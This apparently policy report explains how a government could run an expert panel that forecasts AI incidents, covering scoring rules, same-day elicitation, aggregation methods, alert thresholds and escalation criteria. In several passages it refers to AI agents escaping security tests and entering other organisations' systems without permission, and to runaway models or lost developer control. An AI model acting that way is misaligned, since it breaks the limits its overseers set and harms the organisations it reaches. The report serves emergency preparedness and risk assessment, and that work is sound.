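The scoring rule is proper, so members earn the most on average by reporting their true beliefs, but the differences are small. If members answer about 43 practice questions a month and $100 of the monthly retainer depends on their scores, each question is worth about $2.30. A member who believes 70% but reports 90% would lose about nine cents on average. The payment gives members no reason to lie, but it also gives them little reason to work hard.

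A prize for the best score would be more exciting but much worse, because it would reward members for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose ten members all believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the most accurate answer wins $1,000, with ties sharing the prize. If all ten report 70%, each can expect $100. If one reports 75% while the others stay at 70%, that person wins alone whenever the event happens, and can expect $700. The others will see this and report even higher numbers. Once nine of them report 100%, the tenth does better by reporting 99%, because that wins the whole prize in the 30% of cases in which the event doesn't happen. The official can then learn almost nothing from the reports about what the members believe.

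Real contests with many questions reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) quotes a competitor who searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) says that winners have repeatedly reported more extreme probabilities than they believed. It also shows that forecasters who are far ahead have a reason to misreport, and that skilled ones may hedge towards less extreme numbers to protect their lead.

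A lottery restores honesty. Each of the ten members could get this chance of the $1,000:

1/10 + 1/10 × (average Brier score of the other nine − own Brier score)

The ten members' chances of winning always add up to 100%. Members can't affect each other's scores, so they do best by minimising their own expected score, which means reporting what they believe. However, the incentive is small. A member who scores 0.15 when the others average 0.25 has an 11% chance of winning instead of 10%, which is worth an extra $10. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests lotteries but warns that, with such a weak incentive, people may save effort by entering something close to the group's forecast. It also points out that the reputation for finishing first may be worth more to a forecaster than any money.

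A government panel should therefore pay mainly for taking part, add a small bonus based on a proper score, and publish no leaderboard. Members should see their own scores privately, along with the panel's average. The UK COVID-19 tournament, which did almost the opposite, lost most of its participants after one forecast.

### Questions that may never resolve

An official may ask how likely it was that a runaway model could have disabled a power grid if nobody had stopped it. No event will settle that question, so the organisers cannot score the answers against an outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers and scoring them on how close they come.

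The organisers could divide the panel into two groups that do not communicate. Each member predicts the other group's median and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference. If the other group's median is 12%, the penalty is 0.0004 for a prediction of 10% and 0.078 for a prediction of 40%. A member who expects the others to reason carefully will usually do best by working out the right answer, because careful people are most likely to reach it.

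Karger and colleagues tested this on questions that did resolve. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as forecasters scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. The method could also score things that have no outcome. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using it to judge how revealing a question is, how insightful an explanation is and how much a proposed measure would reduce a risk.

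Reciprocal scoring has a serious flaw for AI incidents, because it rewards members for reporting what careful people can be expected to agree on and penalises knowledge that only one member has. A member who had worked on security tests at a developer might have suspected on 17 July that the Hugging Face attacker had escaped from such a test. If she put the probability at 60% but expected the others to say 5%, reciprocal scoring would have paid her to report 5%. The organisers should ask each member for her own probability and her prediction of the others' median, but pay only for the prediction. They could then call any member whose two numbers are far apart.

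### Dropout and fatigue

*Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of research on combining experts' forecasts, found that more than half of the articles it covered used fewer than ten experts, probably because collecting judgments takes so much time. Some projects got many answers from a few people, including one that collected 452 forecasts from 17 experts. These projects used an online platform, asked simpler questions and told forecasters how accurate they had been.

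Unpaid panels shrink quickly, as the COVID-19 studies showed. A paid panel will shrink more slowly, but members will still change jobs, lose interest or join a developer. If 20% leave each year, a panel of 40 loses eight people, so the organisers must recruit two every quarter to maintain its size. New members have no record on the panel's questions, so with heavy turnover the organisers also lose part of what they have learned about the panel.

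Too many calls will wear out the remaining members. The organisers can set a yearly limit on emergency calls, which also forces officials to decide which incidents deserve one. They can also put half the panel on duty each month, but if each member responds 45% of the time, the chance of getting at least ten answers from 20 people is only 41% (see the table above). A duty roster therefore works only if members respond much more reliably while on duty, perhaps because they earn more that month.

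Calling on members too rarely is also a problem, as Sentinel's reserve shows. Paid weekly practice keeps members used to the software and lets the organisers find out, before an emergency, who has stopped answering.

### How long it takes to judge a panel

Suppose a panel says 10% for a certain kind of event, and the event really happens 20% of the time. An official who relies on the panel will be surprised twice as often as she expects. The number of resolved questions needed to detect the error is

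*n* = [1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)]² ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 86

The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly flagging a calibrated panel to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a miscalibrated one. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance under each rate.

Only questions that the panel answered with about 10% count towards the 86. If the government calls the panel four times a year with ten questions each time, and a fifth of the answers are near 10%, that gives eight useful questions a year. Ten practice questions a week, with the same share near 10%, would add 104. The table gives the time needed to detect errors of different sizes from each source alone.

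| True rate when the panel says 10% | Questions needed | Emergencies only | Weekly practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 316 | 40 years | 3 years |
| 20% | 86 | 11 years | 10 months |
| 30% | 24 | 3 years | 12 weeks |
| 40% | 12 | 18 months | 6 weeks |

Scoring members only on emergencies would take longer than most governments last to reveal even a twofold error, while practice questions could reveal one within a year. The figures for small numbers of questions are rough, but the two columns differ by far too much for that to change the conclusion.

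Judging individual members takes about as long. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and reports that building such a record took nine months. It suggests a quicker first screen that scores people against other forecasters' answers, much as reciprocal scoring does. An organiser could use this kind of screen to choose the first 40 members, then replace its results after a year with scores based on actual outcomes.

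The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one incident are not, because a panel that misjudges the incident will probably get most of them wrong. Practice questions should therefore come from many different events. They should also resemble the questions officials will ask, because a panel that forecasts share prices and football well could still be poorly calibrated on the first night of an AI incident. Officials might ask, for example, whether a company will revise its count of victims within a month, whether a named service will be back online by Friday, or whether a regulator will open an investigation.

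## Running an elicitation round within a day

Once a panel exists, its organisers need a procedure for turning a company's short notice into numerical estimates the same day. The one below takes eight hours, or two if officials can't wait longer. It follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts give private estimates before and after a discussion.

The IDEA protocol normally takes weeks. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested it on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find on one reef. The 76 participants had two weeks for their first estimates, ten days for discussion by email and five days to revise. Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could replace these stages. Nobody appears to have published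 a test of the whole protocol in a single day, so the times below are a proposal that organisers should check in drills.

| Step | Eight-hour round | Two-hour round |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0:00 to 0:30 | 0:00 to 0:10 |
| Questions and evidence file | 0:30 to 1:45, three to six questions | 0:10 to 0:30, two or three questions from a prepared list |
| Private first estimates | 1:45 to 3:45 | 0:30 to 1:15 |
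| Anonymous summary | 3:45 to 4:15 | Dropped |
| Discussion | 4:15 to 5:15 | Phone calls to members with extreme answers, 1:15 to 1:30 |
| Private second estimates | 5:15 to 6:00 | Dropped |
| Combination | 6:00 to 6:30 | 1:30 to 1:40 |
| One-page answer | 6:30 to 8:00, including a check and a call with the official | 1:40 to 2:00 |

### From the alert to the first estimates

The duty officer first phones the official who wants the estimates and asks what they have to decide that day, and by when. A question is worth asking if a different answer could change that decision. Meanwhile the software polls all 40 members on whether they can take part and whether they have any new conflict of interest. Within half an hour the organisers know how many people are available and which skills are missing.

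One organiser then writes the questions while another compiles the evidence file. The file should be no longer than two pages and separate confirmed facts from unconfirmed reports. On 21 July, for example, it could have listed as confirmed that the agents in the Hugging Face breach were OpenAI's. Any assurance that the agents had stopped would have gone under "reported by OpenAI", and the number of agents under "unknown". Each line needs a source and a time. In March 2020, SAGE's modellers were working from figures five to seven days old, and a date beside each number would have made that hard to miss.

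The file should leave out other people's forecasts, including prediction-market prices, because members may anchor on them. Hemming and colleagues gave participants past data only if it was public and they needed it to understand the question.

Members then have two hours to read the file, look for other evidence and answer alone. They may consult people outside the panel, but can discuss only public information with anyone not bound by the same secrecy rules. When estimating a probability, they give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, and then their best estimate. IDEA puts the best estimate last so that members don't build a narrow range around it.

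Questions about a quantity have a fourth step, in which members say how confident they are that the true value lies in their range. The organisers then stretch or shrink every range to the same level of confidence. Suppose a member expects OpenAI to name five more victims, gives a range of 2 to 14 and is 60% confident in it. To get an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60, which gives 1 to 17. Members see the adjusted range and can change it. According to Hemming and colleagues, earlier research found that people were less overconfident when they chose their own level of confidence.

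### Writing a question that can be settled

A question is clear enough if two strangers who read it after the deadline would agree on the answer. On 21 July an official might have asked, "Is this going to happen at another company?" Nobody could score an answer to that, because it has no deadline and "this" could mean an escape, a break-in or merely a careless test. A panel could have answered this version:

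> Between 21 July and 30 September 2026 (UTC), will an AI developer other than OpenAI publicly confirm that one of its models entered another organisation's computer system without permission while the developer or someone working with it was testing the model?

The organisers would add that a confirmation given to a news organisation counts, as does a break-in that happened before 21 July, but that systems the developer rents for the test don't. They would also note that a named organiser will read the developers' websites and two named news agencies on 1 October and settle any dispute.

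The question resolved yes after nine days, with Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July. Its exact wording would have mattered more if the official had asked how many developers would make such a disclosure. A question limited to developers' own tests and announcements would have left out Google, whose case involved an outside laboratory and became public through a newspaper. Counting only break-ins after 21 July might have excluded much of what the companies found when they searched their old records.

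The question is about disclosure because nobody can settle a question about break-ins that stay secret. The government could make disclosure more likely by asking every developer to search its records, so the organisers could ask for two probabilities, one if the government makes that request by 24 July and one if it doesn't. The difference would be an estimate of the request's effect on the chance of disclosure.

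Questions can have problems even after careful review. The agencies that collect the reef data reviewed Hemming and colleagues' questions beforehand, yet two of the 14 turned out to be ambiguous. A third, on stranded turtles, could not be scored because the data collection method changed during the study. An organiser with 75 minutes to write six questions should have templates ready that name a second source in case the main one fails, and should ask two people who won't be answering to read the final wording.

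### What the LEAP dispute shows about wording

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that LEAP's average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard's forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out that the panel had answered a different question. Members had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress.

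The difference is larger than it sounds. The table adapts an example from *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in which a member believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she expects 90% of members to choose "rapid" and sees a 90% chance that it will be the panel's most common choice. If progress is slower, she puts both figures at 20%.

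| What she is estimating | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| The chance of rapid progress | 23% |
| The chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | 36% |
| The percentage of the panel that will choose "rapid", if the score uses squared error | 36% |
| The same percentage, if the score uses absolute error | 20% |

The 36% comes from 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2. LEAP used squared error. Under the same assumptions, a member who followed the wording exactly and answered 23% would believe the chance of rapid progress was only about 4%. Nobody knows how many members answered the question as written, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it.

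The institute corrected the text by early December. Its researchers had chosen the question's wording so that they could score the answers later. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but a vote of the panel would at least produce a result. The researchers also said that the error did not affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it concerned one question out of 18. He proposes asking directly for the chance of rapid progress, then adding scorable questions about the vote.

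An emergency panel can usually avoid the problem by asking about an event that a named source will report. If it must ask about something vaguer, the organisers should repeat the question's wording in the one-page answer and never present a forecast of a vote as a probability. Bouchard also objected that even LEAP's slowest scenario involved a lot of progress and that members could not choose "none of these".

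The answer format also matters, especially for rare events. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The organisers should show both formats beside the answer box, so that a member who types 0.1% also sees "1 in 1,000".

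### Discussion and second estimates

After the first estimates come in, the organisers send members a chart of all the answers with names removed. A facilitator then runs an hour's discussion by call or in writing, starting with the question on which members disagree most. She asks people near both ends of the range to explain their reasoning, without saying whose estimate is whose. She doesn't ask the group to agree, and members then answer again in private.

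Much of the benefit comes from clearing up mistakes. In the reef study, one participant entered 60 for starfish density because he was thinking of percentage coral cover. He changed it to 0.6, and the true figure was 0.14. Another had placed the reef closer to the wrong town. Such errors are likely with a company's first notice, where "accounts affected" might mean customers, employees or software credentials.

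Of the 44 reef participants who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues found a similar improvement among people who used IDEA in IARPA's forecasting tournaments (*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*). Participants who posted more comments and links also had better Brier scores, though they may have been more motivated forecasters. Neither study had a control group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the gain may come from looking at a question twice.

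Hanea and colleagues found little evidence that people who gave narrower ranges were more accurate, so a facilitator should not give confident members more time to speak.

### What a two-hour round loses

A two-hour round drops the discussion and the second estimates but keeps most of the gain in accuracy. In the reef study, the average of a group's first estimates had about a quarter less error than the typical person's. Discussion and revision then cut the groups' error by about another 13%. They also made the groups' 80% ranges contain the truth 77% of the time instead of 69%, a difference of one question out of 13.

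The loss could be greater in an emergency, because nobody would catch a misread question. The organisers should spend 15 minutes phoning the two or three members whose answers are furthest from the rest. Fewer members will also reply in time, so the panel is more likely to fall short of ten answers.

With three hours instead of two, the organisers could send out the anonymous chart and give members 20 minutes to revise their estimates without talking. They should tell the official that a short round's ranges are probably too narrow, and run the full round afterwards if the decision is still open.

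### Combining the estimates

Suppose an official asks how likely it is that a runaway model will shut down part of a power grid within a week, and five members answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 30%. The mean is 6.7%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.3%. To calculate the last figure, the organisers multiply the five odds together (30% is odds of 0.43), take the fifth root, 0.0135, and convert it back to a probability. This is equivalent to the Good Judgment Project's method of averaging log odds.

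The table shows how each method responds if the highest or the lowest member gives a more extreme answer.

| Method | Original answers | Highest is 60% instead of 30% | Lowest is 0.001% instead of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The mean is right if the members have incompatible explanations of the situation, one of them is correct, and the official has no idea which. Each of the five explanations then has a 20% chance of being true, and the one from the member who estimated 30% contributes six percentage points to the mean. If the official instead thinks this member has only a 10% chance of being right, and that the true figure is otherwise about 1%, the answer is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or 3.9%.

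The median is the right summary if the extreme answers are probably mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. It is the safest choice for a panel that has no time to check them. But it would still be 1% if the two members with the highest estimates both said 90%, so it can hide a warning from a well-informed minority.

The geometric mean of odds suits members who interpret the situation in roughly the same way but hold different pieces of evidence, since evidence multiplies odds. If late news doubles every member's odds, the combined odds double too, whereas the odds implied by the mean would rise by only about 65%. Its weakness is that one member who answers 0% makes the combined answer 0% whatever the others say, so the software should refuse 0% and 100%.

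The organisers have to ask the member about the 30%, because no formula can distinguish a typing error from the most important answer of the day. If he meant 0.3%, the mean falls to 0.8% and the methods nearly agree. If he knows that the model was holding passwords to a grid operator's network, the others should hear that before they answer again. If he can't share his reason because of a promise to an employer, his answer should stay in.

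If the 30% estimate still stands after the phone call, the official should see it next to the median. An official who reads only "1%" would not know that one member in five thought the event was 30 times as likely. Hanea and colleagues recommend keeping the individual answers alongside any combined one for this reason.

Some forecasting teams push the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%, as the Good Judgment Project did. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains that averages tend to be too moderate when members know different things, because each member's forecast leaves out what only the others know. It shows that a small push is more likely to help than to harm.

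*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) corrects the direction in which an average forecast should be pushed, which is away from the event's usual frequency. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have found reasons to expect rain, so the adjusted figure should be above 30%. The same applies to rare AI incidents. If a type of escape happens in 0.5% of weeks and a panel says 3%, pushing the figure towards zero would remove the warning. A new panel has no past results to show how far to push, so it should leave its averages unadjusted.

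When members give ranges for a quantity, averaging the ends can produce a range that no member thinks likely. If one member's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, use this example to argue for averaging the probabilities that members give to each possible value, so that the result covers both ranges.

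Cooke and colleagues also compared the two approaches on questions with known answers. In one, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true figure was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 49 studies, combining whole distributions with equal weights gave central estimates 46% closer to the truth, by the researchers' measure, than averaging medians did. Organisers can use free software for this, such as the package that Wilkinson and Gould (2026) describe in *Introducing {aggreCAT}*.

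### Weighting members by their answers to test questions

All these methods treat members equally. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to these questions or soon will. For each one, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions about 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest number, 45% between the lowest and middle numbers, 45% between the middle and highest, and 5% above the highest.

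The model measures how far an expert's results depart from these proportions with the statistic

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the expected share in each of the four groups and *s* is the actual share. It converts the statistic into a calibration score between 0 and 1, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It multiplies that by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and the product sets the expert's weight. The organisers may also drop experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

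Three invented experts each answered ten test questions. For each expert, half of the true values that fell outside the expert's ranges were above them and half were below.

| Expert | True values outside the 90% range | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 84% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | Under 1% |

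Expert C gave the narrowest ranges and has almost no influence, because the calibration score falls much faster than the information score rises.

Testing Cooke's weights on the same questions used to set them can exaggerate how well they work. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites early work in which they beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but warns that this is weak evidence of how they would perform on new questions. To address this, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the other 20% to compare the methods. They repeated this for every possible 80/20 split and averaged the results.

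| Comparison with equal weights | Studies in which Cooke's weights won |
|---|---|
| Same questions, studies up to 2006 | 44 of 45 |
| Same questions, 2006 to 2015 | 32 of 33 |
| One question held back at a time, an early check by another researcher | 9 of 14 |
| 20% of questions held back, 2006 to 2015 | 26 of 33 |
| 20% of questions held back, all studies since 2006 | 42 of 49 |

The last row comes from Cooke and colleagues. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of 42 or more wins would be about two in ten million. So the advantage on new questions is real, at least by the measure they used.

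That measure is Cooke's own, the product of calibration and information, and most of the gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was slightly worse with Cooke's weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Officials who want narrow ranges for planning may welcome this trade-off, but it is less attractive in the first hours of an AI incident, when panels usually give ranges that are too narrow.

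The evidence for Cooke's weights is also weaker on yes-or-no questions, which officials will often ask. Hanea and colleagues applied the weights to their best group of forecasters in 2013–14 and found only a slight improvement in the Brier score, which could have been due to chance. They set and tested the weights on the same year's questions.

Critics doubt that a handful of test questions can separate good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, while many studies use about ten. Calleo's *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) also shows that perfectly calibrated experts can look bad if one surprise affects many test questions at once. In Calleo's simulations,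 a test that should have rejected 5% of such experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 test questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. A panel tested only on AI companies' disclosures in one autumn would have this problem, because a single wave of record searches would affect every answer.

Cooke's weights take no time on the day if the organisers calculate them beforehand from practice questions. But in Cooke and colleagues' studies, the advantage over equal weights was largest when all the weight went to a single best expert, who might be unavailable in an emergency. A sensible plan is to start with equal weights, calculate Cooke's weights privately for a year, and switch only if they do better on questions not used to set them.

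The case for weighting AI models is a little stronger. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging did well when all the models were good, and that Cooke's weights helped more when the group included unreliable ones. An organiser can test a model on hundreds of questions in an afternoon, though the test is only useful if the answers are not in the model's training data.

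### The one-page answer

Officials should get one page, with the numbers first. With invented figures, an answer to the 21 July question might have read as follows.

> The network's estimate is a 55% chance that another developer will confirm a similar break-in by 30 September. Seventeen members answered. Half of them said between 40% and 70%, and the full range was 10% to 85%. The member who said 85% has run such tests and says that test systems are often connected to the internet by mistake. The estimate uses evidence up to 14:00 UTC and would rise if another developer paused its tests. The next update is due on 23 July, or sooner if another company reports an escape.

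The page should give the exact wording of each question and say whether any developer's employees answered separately. Someone who did not write the page should check every figure against the software's output. The duty officer then phones the official, because a conversation is the quickest way to find out whether they have misread a figure, for example by taking 55% to mean "probably not".

### How a round fails

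Most failures leave traces in the panel's own data, so the organisers can look for them before they send the answer.

| Fault | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Members anchor on the first speaker | Second estimates move towards that person's number, though nobody has offered new evidence | Collect first estimates privately, and have the facilitator present the reasons for high and low answers herself |
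| Members anchor on their own first estimates | Few people change anything, even after learning that they misread the question | Ask everyone to confirm or revise each answer |
| Estimates lag behind the news | Answers cluster around the latest reported figure, and each update moves in the same direction | Ask what the figure will be once all the reports are in |
| The evidence is stale | Members cite figures with different dates | Put a time on every line of the file, and reissue it before the second estimates |
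| Members read a question differently | Answers form two separate clusters | Ask someone from each cluster to restate the question |
| Too few members reply | Fewer than ten answers, or none from people with a skill the question needs | Call the reserves, and state the number of answers on the page |

Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink in the reef study. Participants more often anchored on their own estimates, and the typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates. But they were discussing starfish by email over ten days. On a conference call, a senior official's former colleague who speaks first could have more influence on the group.

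Lag is easiest to see in forecasts of a total, such as the number of victims. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, five upward revisions in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, so such a run suggests that the forecasts are lagging. This test does not work for the probability of an event before a deadline, which normally falls each day the event doesn't happen.

Members also drop out between estimates. In the reef study, 18 of 76 people left before the second round, mostly because they were too busy. At that rate, a panel with 17 first estimates would have about 13 second ones. Reusing the missing members' first estimates made the reef groups slightly less accurate, so the organisers should do it only if they would otherwise have fewer than ten answers.

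### What drills can find

Governments often rehearse emergencies, and the exercises have exposed serious faults. The official report on Exercise Cygnus, the UK's 2016 simulation of an influenza pandemic, concluded that the country's plans were not sufficient for a severe one. Crimson Contagion, a similar US exercise in 2019, revealed confusion among federal agencies about who was responsible for what. Mengesha and colleagues report that the UK's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities, was the first to include a red team, a group assigned to look for weaknesses. These exercises tested plans and responsibilities, but no government appears to have published the results of a drill for a panel that gives numerical forecasts of an AI incident.

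In a simple drill, the organisers could send an alert at an unannounced hour, with a realistic first notice from a company, and record how long each step takes and who replies. If 18 of 40 members reply, the response rate is 45%, with an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way. Three drills would reduce that uncertainty to about nine points.

The organisers can also plant faults to see whether anyone notices, such as a week-old figure in the evidence file or a question with two reasonable meanings. To test for anchoring, they could split the members into two calls, and have someone who gave a high estimate speak first in one and someone who gave a low estimate speak first in the other. If the second estimates in the two calls are further apart than the first ones were, the first speakers probably had too much influence. One drill with ten people in each call proves little, so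 the organisers should repeat it with different questions.

The drill scenarios should vary. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 US national planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them. They suggest choosing three yes-or-no features of a crisis, such as whether someone intended the harm, and writing one scenario for each of the eight combinations. At three drills a year, a panel would cover all eight in under three years.

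A drill based on an invented incident can test the procedure but not the forecasts, because the incident has no true outcome. So at least one drill a year should use a real incident that is still unfolding and ask questions that will resolve within weeks. The organisers can then score the first estimates, the second estimates and the combined answer separately. After several such drills, they would know whether the hour of discussion improves the panel's answers enough to justify making officials wait.

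## Setting alert thresholds and getting warnings acted on

An elicitation round gives an official a probability. How the official should respond also depends on the cost of responding and the damage a response would prevent.

### From costs to a threshold

An official who acts pays the cost of acting, *C*, whether or not the crisis comes. An official who waits runs a risk, with probability *p*, of the loss that acting would have avoided, *L*. Acting is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, so the alert threshold is

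*p* = *C* ÷ *L*

Meteorologists have long used this cost-loss rule for decisions such as whether to salt roads before a possible frost. As an invented AI example, suppose that having every large developer search its records and secure its test systems costs $5 million and would prevent $100 million in damage if a crisis followed. The threshold is then a 5% chance of a crisis. The official should wait at 4%, when waiting costs $4 million on average, and act at 6%, when it costs $6 million.

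*L* covers only the damage that the action would prevent. If the order takes so long that half the damage has happened, *L* falls to $50 million and the threshold rises to 10%. Rehearsing the response can make an agency faster, so it can justify acting on weaker evidence.

Whether the panel crosses the threshold can depend on how its estimates are combined. The five estimates of a power-grid shutdown in the last section had a mean of 6.7% and a median of 1%, so with a 5% threshold, only the mean would trigger the order. The agreement that sets the threshold should therefore specify how to combine the estimates. It could also require a call to the official whenever any member's estimate is far above the threshold, so that a lone warning isn't missed when the panel uses the median.

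A low threshold is also hard to check. If events to which the panel gives 5% actually happen 10% of the time, detecting the error would take about 185 resolved questions, by the same formula used for the 10% forecasts in the section on scoring members.

The rule assumes that the official must decide now and cares only about average costs. If the panel will report again in six hours and little damage is likely before then, waiting may be better. If a country couldn't recover from the loss, the official should act at a probability below the threshold. The agency can usually work out *C* in advance, but *L* depends on the incident, so the organisers should ask the panel for a range for *L*. If *L* is between $50 million and $500 million, the threshold for a $5 million response is between 10% and 1%.

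### How many alerts are real

If a government receives 100 reports a year, two of which describe real crises, a panel that flags 90% of the real ones and 10% of the rest would produce an average of 1.8 correct alerts and 9.8 false ones. Only about 16% of its alerts would be real.

A stricter panel would raise fewer false alarms and miss more crises. The table compares four invented settings. The last two columns give the yearly benefit of acting on every alert, assuming that acting avoids $100 million of damage in a real crisis and costs $5 million or $20 million per alert.

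| Real crises flagged | Other reports flagged | Alerts a year | Share that are real | Net benefit at $5 million | Net benefit at $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 30% | 31.4 | 6% | $39 million | −$431 million |
| 90% | 10% | 11.6 | 16% | $122 million | −$52 million |
| 70% | 3% | 4.3 | 32% | $118 million | $53 million |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0 | 51% | $90 million | $60 million |

With the $5 million response, the panel whose alerts are right 16% of the time is the best of the four, because 16% is well above the 5% threshold. With the $20 million response, the threshold is 20%, so acting on every alert from the same panel would lose money. An official can't tell whether a panel raises too many false alarms without knowing how much the response to each alert costs.

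The share of alerts that are real also depends on which reports reach the panel. If the panel received 10,000 reports a year and still only two were real crises, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 1.8 correct alerts. A duty officer should therefore screen the reports first.

### Tiered alerts and the loss of trust

Because cheap responses have low thresholds, a government can agree on several alert tiers, each with its own action. The figures here are again invented, and the avoided loss for each tier is the additional loss it prevents compared with the tier before it.

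| Tier | Action | Cost | Loss avoided | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wake the responsible official and ask the developer for its logs | $100,000 | $20 million | 0.5% |
| 2 | Order every large developer to search its records and secure its tests | $5 million | $100 million | 5% |
| 3 | Make cloud companies suspend the developer's models | $60 million | $200 million | 30% |

California's 2016 earthquake advisory worked roughly this way, since a chance of 1% at most was enough to justify mild precautions.

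Officials may stop paying attention to alerts if most are not followed by a crisis. The evidence from weather warnings is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes and found more deaths where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the later storm.

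An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn put participants in a position closer to an official's. Each night they decided whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. More false alarms lowered their trust, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not noticeably improve their decisions. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast led participants to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

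That supports sending officials the probability along with the alert, and telling them beforehand how often to expect a false one. If 16% of alerts are real, there is a just over 40% chance that the first five will all be false. An official who learns this only after the fifth false alert is likely to conclude that the panel doesn't work.

### Criteria for international escalation

Alerts can also be triggered by criteria other than a probability. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order. The table's first two columns summarise the proposal, and the third adds what a panel could estimate.

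| Criterion | What the assessor asks | What a panel could estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? | The chance that it did |
| 2. Scope | Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? | Nothing, since this is a legal question |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a model's weights? Has the developer lost control? | The chance of each, before anyone confirms it |
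| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | The chance that two incidents have the same cause |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and is it at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | The chance that it will reach level 4 within a week |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? | The chance that it will reach a second country |
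| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | The chance that the affected systems can be restored |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness elsewhere? | The chance of a repeat at another developer |

Assessors escalate an incident if it meets criterion 3, or if its harm reaches level 4 and containing it takes several countries. If an incident meets neither condition but reveals a wider risk, it leads to an "alert", which here means sharing information or offering support. Assessors discard the rest.

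Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One discarded case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A yes-or-no test gives an official little help in deciding what to do in such a case. If a panel estimated a 20% chance that AI had given real help, the official could weigh that against the downsides of warning other governments.

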